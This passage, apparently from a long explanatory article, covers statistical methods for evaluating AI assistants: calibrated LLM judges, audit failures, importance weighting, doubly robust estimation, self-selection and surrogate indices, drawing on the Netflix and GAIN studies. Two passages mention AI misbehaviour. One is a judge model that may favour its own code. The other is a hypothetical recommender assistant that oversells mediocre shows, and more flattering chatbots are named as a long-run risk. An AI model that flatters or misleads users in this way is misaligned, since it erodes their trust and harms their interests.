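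Landesberg and Narayan prefer to refit a calibration that has failed its audit, because adding a constant corrects only the average and leaves the errors at individual scores. That is a good reason to refit if the team also wants to know which customers do better, but the average treatment effect requires only the average. Afrin and Shihab's experiments suggest that even a few labels from the new setting help with individual predictions. A simple recalibration using 16 such labels did harm in 9% of transfers, compared with 34% for a calibration carried over from another task. Most of their judges were small models, and each task had only 40 items, so the exact figures may not apply to larger systems.

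The *CJE* documentation uses a synthetic example to show how a calibration borrowed from another policy can mislead. Two assistants answer the same 20 prompts, and human raters label ten of the production assistant's answers and none of the candidate's.

| | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Production assistant | 0.786 | 0.696 to 0.876 |
| Candidate | 0.824 | 0.766 to 0.882 |
| Difference | +0.038 | −0.027 to +0.102 |

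The candidate has the narrower interval, although nobody has labelled any of its answers. Its interval accounts for random variation in the prompts and uncertainty in fitting the curve, but not for the possibility that the curve is wrong for this assistant. The software marks the estimate as "borrowed calibration" and calculates that a difference of −0.038 between the assistants' mean residuals would reduce the apparent gain to zero. The documentation recommends that teams comparing only a few policies label a random sample of answers from each.

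### A model that judged its own code

A second experiment used MBPP, short programming problems with unit tests that check whether the code works. The base policy was GPT-4o, and GPT-4o-mini was both the judge and one of the other policies. The calibration failed Landesberg and Narayan's audit on GPT-4o-mini's own code, with a mean residual of −0.065 (p = 0.006). They attribute the failure to the model's preference for its own output or style, and advise against using any model to judge itself without an audit.

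The pass rates suggest a simpler explanation than self-preference, which is that the judge could not tell good code from bad. GPT-4o's code passed the tests 87.4% of the time and GPT-4o-mini's 80.9%, a difference of exactly 6.5 points. The calibrated judge must therefore have given GPT-4o-mini an average of about 87.4%, the same as the base policy. A judge that could not tell good code from bad would give this result for any weaker model, even without favouritism. Landesberg and Narayan report elsewhere that the judge's J on code was only 0.05, barely better than guessing. To isolate self-preference, they would need to compare GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on its own code with its verdicts on equally faulty code from another model.

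The same weakness affects the experiment's successes. Two variants of GPT-4o passed the audit, with pass rates of 87.2% and 87.4%. A calibration that ignored the code and always predicted 87.4% would have passed too. With 97 labels, calibration reduced the typical error for these two policies from 0.048 to 0.033. But the plain success rate among 97 labelled answers from the base policy would have had an error of about 0.034, so the judge seems to have contributed almost nothing.

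The Arena experiment is more convincing because the judge's scores helped to rank the policies. However, the policies that passed the audit had values close to the base policy's, at around 0.75, so the evidence for transport comes mainly from candidates that were about as good as the base policy.

### Rogan–Gladen and the share of good answers

Landesberg and Narayan also compared calibration with the Rogan–Gladen correction for pass/fail judges, using 9,999 Arena preference pairs and a judge with a J of about 0.41. Rogan–Gladen requires a cut-off to turn each score into a verdict, and they used the best of five cut-offs.

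| | Calibration | Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error | 0.004 | 0.061 |
| Half-width of the 95% interval | 0.015 | 0.136 |
| Intervals that contain the true value | 96.4% | 98.9% |

Calibration was far more precise. It uses the whole score instead of a verdict, and it does not divide by J.

Calibration lost this advantage when the labelled set had a different share of positive cases from the test set, where about 51% were positive. When 30% of the labelled set was positive, calibration underestimated the true rate by 0.14, and when 70% was positive, it overestimated the rate by 0.14. Rogan–Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.007 throughout. When the shares matched, calibration again had the smaller error, 0.009 compared with 0.032 for Rogan–Gladen.

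Labelling a random sample of the base policy's answers prevents a mismatch for the base policy, but the same problem returns when the candidate is better or worse. The shop's pass/fail judge shows how. Suppose it has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 for both assistants, and that 70% of the baseline's answers and 66% of the candidate's are correct. Among the baseline's answers, 91.3% of those that the judge passes are correct, and so are 22.6% of those that it fails. The judge passes 66.2% of the candidate's answers, so the calibrated estimate for the candidate is

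0.662 × 0.913 + 0.338 × 0.226 = 0.681.

Calibration puts the effect at −1.9 points instead of the true −4, even though the judge's error rates are the same for both assistants. A weaker assistant makes more mistakes for the judge to miss, so a pass is less reliable evidence that its answer is correct. The Rogan–Gladen correction recovers the candidate's true value exactly, at (0.662 − 0.2)/0.7 = 0.66.

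The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that the judge has the same error rates for both policies, while reusing one policy's calibration for the other assumes that answers with the same score are equally good on average. These assumptions generally cannot both hold if the policies differ in quality and the judge makes mistakes. If the error rates are the same, a calibration fitted to the baseline pulls the candidate's estimate towards the baseline's value, understating both gains and losses. Labelling answers from both policies avoids having to choose between the assumptions.

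### What it costs

With 5,000 prompts and five policies, the cheapest version of the method cost about a fourteenth as much as labelling everything:

| | Oracle labels | Oracle cost | Judge cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle rates every response | 25,000 | $55.00 | – | $55.00 |
| Oracle rates 5% of the base policy's responses | 250 | $0.55 | $3.50 | $4.05 |

At this sample size, the calibrated estimates rank about 99% of policy pairs correctly. The 94% in the earlier table is lower because it also averages over smaller samples. For a single policy, the saving is about ninefold because the calibration isn't shared with other policies.

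These totals leave out the audits. Labelling 100 responses from each of the other four policies with the oracle adds only $0.88. With human labels at an assumed $2 each, labelling every response would cost $50,000 and the calibration $500, but auditing the same four policies with 800 labels each would add $6,400. The audits would reduce the saving from about a hundredfold to about sevenfold, and most of the budget would go on checking whether the calibration can be reused.

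Landesberg and Narayan also derive how to divide a budget between labels and judge scores. Let n be the number of scored prompts and m the number of labels, with costs c_S and c_Y each. If the variance is σ²_eval/n + σ²_cal/m, the best ratio for one policy is

m/n = √(c_S/c_Y) × √(σ²_cal/σ²_eval).

With 1,000 prompts and 50 labels, the calibration accounted for 90% of the variance, which implies a ratio σ²_cal/σ²_eval of 0.45. At that ratio and the oracle's price, it would be best to label about 17% of the prompts instead of 5%. If labels cost $2 and the other figures stayed the same, the best share would be about 0.6%. The formula minimises only variance, so these shares don't include any labels for finding or removing a bias in the candidate's estimate.

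### GPT-5 in place of people

The Arena experiment did not measure any real-world outcome, and the *CJE* documentation describes it as "a model-reference study, not human validation". The rating instructions list relevance, helpfulness, clarity and completeness but not accuracy, so a fluent answer with a false claim might score well. The judge and the oracle also come from the same company and followed identical instructions. If both overrate certain styles, calibrating the judge against the oracle will preserve that bias, and an audit that uses GPT-5's labels will not detect it.

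GPT-5 rated each response only once, at a setting that makes its ratings vary. This adds some noise to the true values, but this noise is a much smaller concern than a shared bias.

The documentation also reports a check against physicians' grades on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. Across 29,511 records, each pairing a response with a grading criterion, GPT-4o-mini overestimated how often a majority of physicians would judge the criterion met by 24.5 percentage points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 13.0 points. After calibration on 5% of the labels, the estimates came within 1.4 to 2.1 points of the physicians' overall figure. This was a single replay of existing data to test whether calibration can correct an overconfident judge. It did not test whether a calibration from one policy suits another. Because the physicians graded text, their grades measure how good the advice looked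 to experts, not what happened to patients.

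## What usage logs can identify about a policy that was not used

Unlike a grade for a text, usage logs can record what happened to people. The shop has months of conversations in which its baseline answered, and it knows which customers had to write again. If those records could also show how a candidate policy would have done, the shop would need neither a judge nor a live test. How much they can show about the candidate depends on how the recorded responses were chosen.

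### Reweighting the baseline's responses

Suppose the baseline answered every customer and drew each response at random. Importance weighting gives more weight to logged responses that the candidate would have given more often than the baseline did, and less weight to those it would have given less often.

The method follows from the definition of a policy's value. Let x be the customer's message and a the response. Multiplying and dividing by the baseline's probability of each response gives

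V(candidate) = Σₓ P(x) Σₐ π_baseline(a | x) W(x, a) E[Y(a) | x],

where W(x, a) = π_candidate(a | x) / π_baseline(a | x).

This is now an average over responses that the baseline gives. The baseline picked each response using only x and random numbers, so no hidden trait of the customer can have influenced the choice. The average recorded outcome after response a to message x is therefore E[Y(a) | x], and

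V(candidate) = E_baseline[W × Y].

In the earlier example of customers who ask how to return a lamp, the candidate sends the right form with probability 0.8 and a vague paragraph otherwise. Its value is 0.80. The baseline sends each response half the time.

| Response | Times logged | Successes | Weight | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | 500 | 450 | 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 | 720 |
| Vague paragraph | 500 | 200 | 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 | 80 |

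The baseline succeeded 650 times in 1,000. The weighted total is 800, so we can recover the candidate's value of 0.80 from the logs even though the candidate was never used.

Overlap enters through the division. If the candidate would offer to send a courier and the baseline never did, the weight is undefined and the logs hold nothing about couriers. A very small probability is almost as bad. If the baseline had sent the form only 1% of the time, ten forms would carry a weight of 80 each, and one more success among them would raise the estimate by 8 points. The effective sample size measures this loss:

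ESS = (Σ W)² / Σ W².

It is about 735 out of 1,000 when the baseline sends the form half the time, and about 16 when the baseline sends it 1% of the time.

### The doubly robust estimator

The shop can combine its logs with a calibrated judge. Instead of assuming that the candidate's average residual is zero, it can use importance weighting to estimate that residual from the baseline's logs:

V(candidate) = E_candidate[f] + E_baseline[W × (Y − f)].

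The doubly robust estimator averages the predictions over fresh responses from the candidate, then adds the weighted average residual from the logs.

Suppose the judge is so poor that f predicts 0.7 for both the form and the vague paragraph. The first term is then 0.70. In the logs, forms average 0.2 above the prediction and vague paragraphs average 0.3 below it, so the correction is 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.10, and the estimate is 0.80. Now suppose f correctly predicts 0.9 and 0.4 but the weights are wrong. The residuals average zero for each response, so the correction is zero whatever the weights, and the estimate is again 0.80. The estimate is therefore correct if either the predictions or the weights are correct, but if both are wrong, the correction can make it worse.

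### Why long responses leave so little overlap

The lamp example has two possible responses. A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of the response is the product of its token probabilities, so small differences between policies in those probabilities multiply.

Landesberg and Narayan measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence per token. This is the average natural logarithm of the ratio of the candidate's probability for a token to the baseline's, taken over text the candidate generates and measured in nats. A divergence of 0.03 nats means that each token in this text is typically about 3% more likely under the candidate than under the baseline. Over L tokens, the typical ratio is e^(0.03L).

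| Response length in tokens | Total divergence in nats | Typical probability ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 25 | 0.75 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 3 | 20 |
| 200 | 6 | 400 |
| 500 | 15 | 3.3 million |

Chatbot responses are often 100 to 500 tokens long. A typical 200-token response from the candidate is about 400 times as likely under the candidate as under the baseline. Such responses are rare in the logs, and the few that appear get very large weights, while nearly all the others get weights close to zero. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) points out that the doubly robust correction can then become negligible. When it does, the estimate depends almost entirely on the judge's predictions, and a team may not notice that the logs have contributed almost nothing.

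Landesberg and Narayan also simulated the collapse using exactly known probabilities. For medium and large changes in policy, the share of logged responses typical of the new policy fell from over 80% to under 1% as responses grew from 25 to 400 tokens. The error from reweighting rose from about 0.02 to about 0.5, while the error from fresh responses stayed near 0.01.

The proof treats tokens as independent draws, and 0.03 nats is an illustration, not a measurement of real policies. Two real models might differ mainly in how they open a response and very little after that. In the simulation, the outcome depended only on the first token, so reweighting by that token alone would have avoided the collapse. The problem arises from weighting the whole text when only part of it affects the outcome, but a team seldom knows which part.

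### What happened with the Arena logs

Landesberg and Narayan tried reweighting on the five Arena policies, using the base policy's responses as the logs. They also stabilised the weights by replacing the raw ratios with smoother weights that depend on the judge's score and have an average of 1. The table shows how often each method put a pair of policies in the right order.

| Method | Calibrated by score | Calibrated by score and length |
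|---|---|---|
| Logs with raw weights | 38.3% | 37.4% |
| Logs with stabilised weights | 47.1% | 46.5% |
| Doubly robust, raw weights | 78.3% | 79.1% |
| Doubly robust, stabilised weights | 90.9% | 94.1% |
| Fresh responses only | 91.8% | 94.4% |

Random guessing would get 50%. Always ranking the deliberately unhelpful policy last and guessing the rest would get 70%, so the reweighted logs often failed to identify even that policy, which was designed to mislead people.

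Landesberg and Narayan had expected stabilisation to solve the problem, because it raised the effective sample size so much:

| Policy | Effective sample size, raw | Effective sample size, stabilised | Logged responses typical of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| Parallel universe | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% |
| Premium | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% |
| Unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% |

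A high effective sample size shows only that the weights are even. If every weight were 1, the effective sample size would be 100%, and the estimate for every policy would be the baseline's own average. The stabilised weights are close to 1. When weights average 1, the estimate differs from the baseline's average by the covariance between weights and calibrated scores, which cannot exceed the product of their standard deviations. An effective sample size of 95.4% implies that the weights have a standard deviation of 0.22. If the calibrated scores had a standard deviation of 0.1, the estimate could differ from the baseline's average by at most 0.022. The typical error in a policy's value was only 0.025, about the same as with fresh responses, even though the ranking was no better than chance. That figure leaves out the unhelpful policy. The error was probably small because the other policies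 were all about as good as the baseline, and their estimates stayed near the baseline's average.

Landesberg and Narayan give two reasons for the failure. One is that the response probabilities were unreliable. They computed these probabilities by teacher forcing, which means feeding a stored response back into a model and reading off the probability of each token. The clone used the same model and prompt as the baseline, so every weight should have been 1 and the raw effective sample size should have been 100%, but it was 26%. Possible causes include rounding errors that build up over a long text, differences in how software splits text into tokens, and a hosting service that doesn't return the same numbers every time.

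Their other reason is poor coverage, since the baseline rarely produced the kinds of responses the other policies favour. If a region of typical responses has probability α under the candidate and β under the baseline, they prove that the standard error of a reweighted estimate from n responses is at least

σ × α/√(βn) × √(1 + χ²),

where σ is the smallest standard deviation of the outcome for any response in the region and χ² measures how differently the two policies spread their probability within it. For the three policies other than the clone, they calculate that these terms inflate the standard error 24 to 61 times.

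They say they cannot cleanly separate the two causes. If coverage were the only problem, the clone would have had an effective sample size near 100%. They also argue that if bad probabilities were the only problem, stabilisation should have improved the ranking more. That argument is weaker, because stabilisation flattens real differences between policies along with the errors. Their coverage figures don't separate the causes either. With α at 0.9 and β between 0.19 and 0.49, the coverage term α/√β is only 1.3 to 2.1, so nearly all the inflation must come from χ², which depends on the same probabilities that went wrong for the clone.

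Each problem also occurs in other work. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) studies policies that generate N responses and keep the one with the highest score. Its weights depend on how a response ranks among others to the same prompt, so errors in text probabilities don't affect them. On a set of maths problems, the effective sample size still fell from 3,973 prompts at N = 1 to about 25 at N = 256. *Advantage Matching* (2026) reports that the average weight for whole responses moved away from 1 during a reasoning model's training, and attributes this to a mismatch between the model and the version that generated the responses. Correct weights average 1 in the long run, so the average is a useful check, although a sample's average can differ from 1 when a few weights are very large, even if every probability is right.

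The doubly robust result is less informative than it looks. The correction in this benchmark weighted the gap between two versions of the same calibration curve, one fitted to all the oracle's labels and the other to part of them, instead of using the labels directly. That gap is usually small, so the method had little chance to outperform fresh responses. The benchmark also did not test the main advantage of real logs, which is that they may contain outcomes nobody can observe for a fresh response. It used the same judge to score both logged and fresh responses.

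### Where reweighting still works

Landesberg and Narayan recommend against relying on logs alone unless at least 70% of the logged responses are typical of the candidate. Among the Arena policies, only the clone qualified. They suggest that reweighting may still suit short outputs, very small changes to a policy and choices among a few tools.

The shop could use it to test a new rule for handing customers to human agents, with the rest of the assistant unchanged. If the baseline hands over borderline cases at random, with a recorded probability between 0.3 and 0.7, no weight can exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3. The length of the assistant's answers then doesn't affect the weights.

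Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, reweighted choices of this kind for an AI health coach. Each choice combined a tool, or no tool, with a concise or detailed style, which gave eight combinations. They capped weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of the weights. Always using a tool had an estimated total value of 0.304, compared with 0.044 for never using one. However, it scored slightly lower on both of the components they reported separately, so its lead depends on how the total weights those components for users with different levels of health literacy. It also seemed to harm users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. The pilot had only seven users across four groups defined by literacy and confidence, so at least one group had no more than one person. The coach had not recorded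 the probabilities of its choices, so Ozolcer and Bae had to estimate them.

Overlap can be poor even when there are few options. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) tests rules for choosing which k cases receive a treatment. When the old rule's choices disagreed with the new one's, making the old rule less random raised the share of settings with a bias above 10% from 8% to 32%. When the two rules agreed, the same change barely affected overlap. The effective sample size correlated only moderately (−0.41) with the size of the error.

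Xiang and colleagues propose a method that keeps longer texts but doesn't use their probabilities. They convert each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and give more weight to labelled baseline responses whose embeddings are close to those of the candidate's responses. They then use the weighted residuals to correct the judge's predictions for the candidate. In their tests, this was more accurate than importance weighting and than PPI with labels from the old model. The method works only if the judge makes similar errors on responses with similar embeddings. That may not hold for "Your refund will arrive in three days" and "Your refund will arrive in thirty days", which may have very similar embeddings although only one is true.

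### When users choose the model

So far the baseline has answered everyone. Now suppose the shop lets customers choose between the two assistants. The menu describes the candidate as more advanced, so people with hard problems tend to pick it.

| | Baseline | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Success on hard tickets | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Success on easy tickets | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Share of its tickets that are hard | 20% | 80% |
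| Success rate in the log | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Success rate on an even mix | 0.675 | 0.75 |

In the log, the candidate looks worse by 0.12 because the difficulty of the tickets confounds the comparison. It is better on both kinds of ticket, and would be better by 0.075 overall if each assistant faced an even mix.

If the shop had recorded each ticket's difficulty, it could compare the assistants on hard and easy tickets separately and average the results. Often the shop can't record difficulty, because two customers may send the same message when one has a much harder problem. Without that information, the log would look the same if difficulty made no difference and the assistants' true success rates were 0.78 and 0.66 for everyone, which would make the candidate worse by 0.12. The shop could not distinguish these two situations by collecting more of the same records.

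Calibrating a judge on the log doesn't solve this. If customers with hard problems mostly choose the candidate, the candidate's usual style of answer will be associated with poor outcomes in the log even when the answers are good.

### A small experiment combined with replay

Jin and Syrgkanis add two sources of data to the log: a small experiment that assigns models at random, and a replay of stored messages through each model. The experiment shows how well a given response works, and replay shows how often each model would give it. Let r(x, a) be the average outcome in the experiment when message x received response a. Their theorem states that

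V(π) = Σₓ P(x) Σₐ π(a | x) r(x, a),

where the probabilities π(a | x) come from replay.

For example, when a message asks about a late refund, a direct link to the refund's status succeeds 80% of the time in the experiment and a general explanation 50%. In replay, the candidate sends the link 70% of the time and the baseline 40%. The candidate's value for this message is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71, and the baseline's is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.62.

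The theorem needs a model to affect the outcome only through its response. This fails if one assistant is slower, or if customers trust the one with the more impressive name. It also rests on five numbered assumptions:

- **Randomisation (A1).** The experiment assigns models by chance, so hidden traits such as the difficulty of a customer's problem don't affect which model answers.
- **Valid replay and support (A2).** Replay produces responses with the same probabilities as live use, and any response that appears in replay could also have appeared in the experiment. Replay with yesterday's stock levels would break the first part.
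- **A stable outcome (A3).** For a given message, response and hidden trait, outcomes follow the same pattern in the log, in the experiment and after a rollout. A change in the shop's refund process between the experiment and the rollout could break this.
- **No hidden influence on the response (A4).** Once the message and model are fixed, hidden traits don't affect what the model writes. If an assistant remembers earlier chats, the shop must store that memory as part of x.
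- **The same population (A5).** The messages in the experiment represent those in the population the shop cares about. If they don't, the theorem still gives values for individual messages, but their average may be wrong for the shop's customers.

In the proof, A1 and A4 together imply that, among people who sent the same message in the experiment, hidden traits are unrelated to the response they received. The score r(x, a) is therefore free of self-selection. A3 lets the shop apply that score to a rollout, A2 lets it average the score over replayed responses, and A5 lets it average over messages. The proof doesn't use the log, which can make the estimate more precise but doesn't contribute to identification.

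The theorem covers only models that took part in the experiment. For those, A1, A3 and A5 already identify the average effect by simple subtraction, as in any randomised test. Replay mainly adds precision, because an outcome recorded for one model's response also helps to score similar responses from the others. The same steps would also work for an untested candidate if every response it gives could have come from a tested model. That would be more useful for a release decision, but long responses almost never recur word for word, so the shop would have to predict r(x, a) from similar texts. This would avoid extremely large weights, but a candidate with a new style could still get the wrong score.

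### Results on summaries and code

Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of using the log on two tasks. The summarisation task used 48 difficult news articles, 20 summarisation systems and scores from an AI judge. The researchers created logs in which four simulated types of reader favoured different systems, and experiments that assigned systems at random.

The main measure was regret, the loss from recommending the system with the best predicted score for an article instead of the truly best one. With 2,000 log records and 20 randomised records, regret was 0.0170 using the randomised records alone and 0.0128 using the best method that included the log. With 200 randomised records, using them alone was slightly better, at 0.0121 against 0.0128. Over 48 settings, a method that pooled both sources had the best average rank and the log alone had the second best, so self-selection seems to have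 done little damage to recommendations in this benchmark.

Errors in each system's average score are more relevant to a release decision, and they lead to different conclusions. The table shows typical errors with 20,000 log records. The corrected columns add a doubly robust term based on the experiment's residuals. The term's weights depend on the known chance of assigning each system, one in twenty, and not on the probability of the text.

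| Source of the scoring rule | 100 randomised records | 100, corrected | 800 randomised records | 800, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | 0.048 | 0.046 | 0.048 | 0.031 |
| Log and experiment pooled | 0.048 | 0.072 | 0.048 | 0.033 |
| Experiment, with text features learned from the log | 0.023 | 0.075 | 0.019 | 0.030 |
| Experiment only | 0.109 | 0.250 | 0.060 | 0.080 |

The method that learned only text features from the log was the most accurate here, although it had the worst average rank for recommendations. The correction removed part of the log's bias with 800 randomised records but mostly added noise with 100, or about five per system. It cut the error from 0.066 to 0.015 in a separate simulation with strong self-selection, a deliberately crude scoring rule and 3,200 randomised records.

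The coding task used real software issues and one stored patch from each agent. Jin and Syrgkanis varied how much the outcome depended on whether the patch worked, as opposed to its size and focus. When only size and focus counted, features learned from the log gave regret 0.0039 lower than the best method that used logged outcomes. When the value of working patches had its full weight, their regret was 0.0415 higher. Those features explained 35% of the variation in the first outcome but only 8% in the second. Information in the log about a patch's size and focus was of little help in predicting whether it worked.

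The logs and experiments in both tasks came from resampling stored outputs, so the tasks compare estimation methods but do not test whether the theorem's assumptions hold in a live service. Jin and Syrgkanis advise confirming deployment decisions with a live randomised test.

### Why replay fails after the first turn

A stored conversation contains the user's response to the baseline's first reply, but the user might have responded differently to the candidate's reply, or not at all.

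Suppose 60 of every 100 customers have easy problems and 40 have hard ones. The baseline solves every easy problem with its first reply, so only the 40 customers with hard problems write again. The candidate starts by asking everyone a clarifying question, and its second reply then solves 90% of easy problems and 30% of hard ones. Its true success rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66. If the shop replays the candidate on the stored second messages, it gets a success rate of 0.30, because those messages all come from customers with hard problems. Even that figure assumes the baseline's conversations contain the details the candidate would have asked for.

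Redefining x doesn't make the theorem apply. If x is only the first message, later replies depend on what the customer goes on to reveal, so hidden traits influence the responses and A4 fails. If x is the whole conversation so far, x depends on which assistant was talking, so the stored conversations don't represent those the candidate would have.

Importance weighting can in principle handle several turns by multiplying the weights for each turn, as long as the baseline made every choice at random with known probabilities. But if the candidate is twice as likely as the baseline to make the recorded choice at each of ten turns, the conversation gets a weight of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Ozolcer and Bae avoided multiplying weights by evaluating each turn separately, and they do not claim to estimate a policy's value over a whole conversation. Their method takes the conversation up to each turn as given,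 so it misses any effect of a choice on later turns. The shop could include those effects by randomly assigning whole conversations to one assistant or the other, but that would again require a live test.

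## Two hundred Netflix tests: predicting long-run effects from early measurements

A live test can cover whole conversations, but it usually ends long before a company knows whether its customers stayed. Netflix's five-week test of AI-written explanations, for example, was too short to show an effect on subscriptions. Companies therefore often predict the long-run outcome from customers' behaviour in the first days or weeks. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) derives the conditions under which such a prediction gives the right average treatment effect.

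### The surrogate index

Suppose a fictional streaming service has built a new version of the AI assistant that helps members choose what to watch. The outcome, Y, is 1 if a member still subscribes after six months. The service wants to decide in two weeks, and it has two sets of data:

| | Early behaviour (S) | Still subscribed (Y) | Assistant (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past members | recorded | recorded | not needed |
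| Members in the new test | recorded | not yet known | assigned at random |

From the past members, the service learns the expected outcome for each pattern of early behaviour S and background characteristics X:

f(s, x) = E_past[Y | S = s, X = x].

This function is the surrogate index. The service applies it to everyone in the new test and subtracts the baseline group's average index from the candidate group's. This is the same calibration method as before, with early behaviour in place of a judge's score.

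For example, past members who watched an hour more in their first two weeks might have been 2 percentage points more likely to stay. If the candidate raises early viewing by two hours, the estimated effect on retention is an increase of 4 percentage points.

### Three assumptions and a proof

Let D be 1 for members who get the candidate and 0 for those who get the baseline. Athey and colleagues make three assumptions:

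- **Randomisation.** Among members of the new test with the same X, D is independent of the potential outcomes, both early and late. Every kind of member could get either assistant.
- **Surrogacy.** Among members of the new test with the same S and X, D is independent of Y. Each pattern of early behaviour can occur under either assistant.
- **Comparability.** Among people with the same S and X, Y has the same distribution in the past data as in the new test. Any pattern that occurs in the new test can also occur in the past data.

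The proof rewrites the average potential outcome under assistant d until only known quantities remain. All averages are over the population of the new test.

| Step | E[Y(d)] equals | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | E[ E[Y \| D = d, X] ] | Randomisation |
| 2 | E[ E[ E[Y \| S, D = d, X] \| D = d, X ] ] | An average equals the average of its group averages |
| 3 | E[ E[ E[Y \| S, X] \| D = d, X ] ] | Surrogacy removes D from the inner average |
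| 4 | E[ E[ f(S, X) \| D = d, X ] ] | Comparability replaces the inner average with the one from past data |

If a coin flip assigns the assistants, step 4 is the average of f among members who got assistant d, so the effect is E[f | D = 1] − E[f | D = 0]. Because the proof uses only averages, conditions on mean residuals, such as transport, would be enough.

The service cannot check the three assumptions with these data, because no member's record contains both D and Y. If surrogacy or comparability fails, randomisation still guarantees that the subtraction gives the candidate's true effect on the index. But the index is a weighted mix of early behaviours, so this effect may not match the effect on retention.

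When comparability fails, the resulting error cancels if it is the same for both groups, as with a judge's residuals. When surrogacy fails, the error usually differs between the groups, so it doesn't cancel.

Athey and colleagues tried the method on GAIN, a Californian job-training programme that MDRC evaluated in a randomised trial in the late 1980s. In Riverside County, the programme raised participants' average employment rate over the next nine years by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set this result aside and built an index from 13,725 people in three other places. The table shows, in percentage points, how well they could have predicted the nine-year effect from early data.

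| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The programme's effect faded, so extrapolating the early gains would have nearly doubled the estimate. The index's estimate was close with six quarters of data but far too low with one. After one quarter, trainees were still 5.0 percentage points more likely to work than untrained people with the same early record and background, so surrogacy clearly failed. After six quarters, the gap was only 0.2 percentage points. But the researchers needed the nine-year results to know that six quarters were enough, and a company with a new product has no such results.

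### What Netflix found

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) checked the method on 200 A/B tests at Netflix. The tests had 1,098 arms in total, each a version of a personalisation algorithm that was compared with a control. The long-run outcome was each member's average daily value of a metric over 63 days, and the index predicted it from the metric's values on the first 14 days. The researchers trained the index on data from either the same members before the test or another test of a similar product.

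They assumed that Netflix would launch a version if its effect was positive and statistically significant. The 14-day index and the 63-day result led to the same decision about 95% of the time. Of the versions that the index would have launched, the 63-day result supported 79% (the precision). Of the versions that the 63-day result would have launched, the index caught 65% (the recall). Together these percentages imply roughly the following counts per 1,000 arms:

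| | Launch at 63 days | No launch at 63 days |
|---|---|---|
| Index favours launch | 62 | 17 |
| Index does not favour launch | 34 | 887 |

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because a rule that never launched anything would have agreed with the 63-day result about 90% of the time. The recall is more informative and shows that the index missed about a third of the successes. Its mistaken launches were fairly safe, since none had a significantly negative effect at 63 days.

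The comparison also favours the index in two ways. The first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average, so the index is partly predicting data it already contains. And if one group by chance has keener viewers, both results shift in the same direction, so they agree more often without either being more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues argue that faster testing can make up for the missed successes. If each short test finds only 65% as many successes as a long one, a company needs 1/0.65, or about 1.5 times, as many tests to find the same number. Cutting tests from two months to two weeks could allow up to four times as many. The argument assumes that extra tests take few resources, that the additional ideas are as good as the existing ones, and that the gains from separate launches add up. The first assumption would probably not hold for a team that has to train a new model for each test. But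 the successes that the index misses are probably smaller than average, so the company may lose less than 35% of the total gain.

These were product tests on a streaming service, and most changed a recommendation system that members already used. They do not show that two weeks of conversations with an AI assistant predict whether people will keep using it or whether it benefits them. The long run in these tests was also only 63 days, so a harm that appears after four months would be missing from both results.

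*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) provides some evidence over a longer period. It shows that the same three assumptions identify the value V(π) of a policy that decides which customers get an offer. The study used six months of reading and payment records to predict the long-run revenue from a discount that *The Boston Globe* had given to randomly chosen subscribers. A targeting policy learned from these predictions performed about as well as one learned from the actual long-run revenue, although the comparison had little power to detect a difference.

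### A predicted gain and a real loss

The streaming service's candidate raises early viewing by two hours, so the index predicts a gain in retention of 0.04. Suppose this part of the prediction is right, and the extra viewing really does persuade some members to stay. But the candidate also oversells, describing mediocre shows as unmissable. Members slowly stop trusting its suggestions, and this lowers retention by 0.06. The true effect is

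0.04 − 0.06 = −0.02.

Suppose the baseline keeps 80% of members. The service expects the candidate to keep 84%, but it keeps 78%. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox: the early measurement predicts a gain, and the long-run effect is a loss. Surrogacy fails here because members who watched ten hours under the candidate are less likely to stay than those who watched the same amount under the baseline.

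Athey and colleagues use clickbait to illustrate the problem. If past adverts were informative, people who clicked on them were often interested in the product, so clicks predicted purchases. A misleading advert gets more clicks without making anyone more interested. Adding time spent on the website to the index would reduce the error, since people who feel tricked tend to leave quickly. The streaming service could likewise record how often members abandon a recommended show after ten minutes.

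*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought reversals were rare, but they named three kinds of change where the risk is higher: changes to content quality, aggressive attempts to make money from game players, and some pricing experiments.

For a random group of users, Facebook turned off several quality signals in its ranking system, including one that demoted clickbait. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but it recovered by three months and rose above that of the comparison group. Making a chatbot more flattering is probably more like these changes than like an ordinary adjustment to a recommendation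 algorithm.

### When free time drives both viewing and retention

Surrogacy can fail even if the candidate affects the outcome only through the early measurements. Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates*, give the example of a streaming service whose subscribers differ in how much free time they have. Those with more free time watch more and are also more likely to keep their subscriptions.

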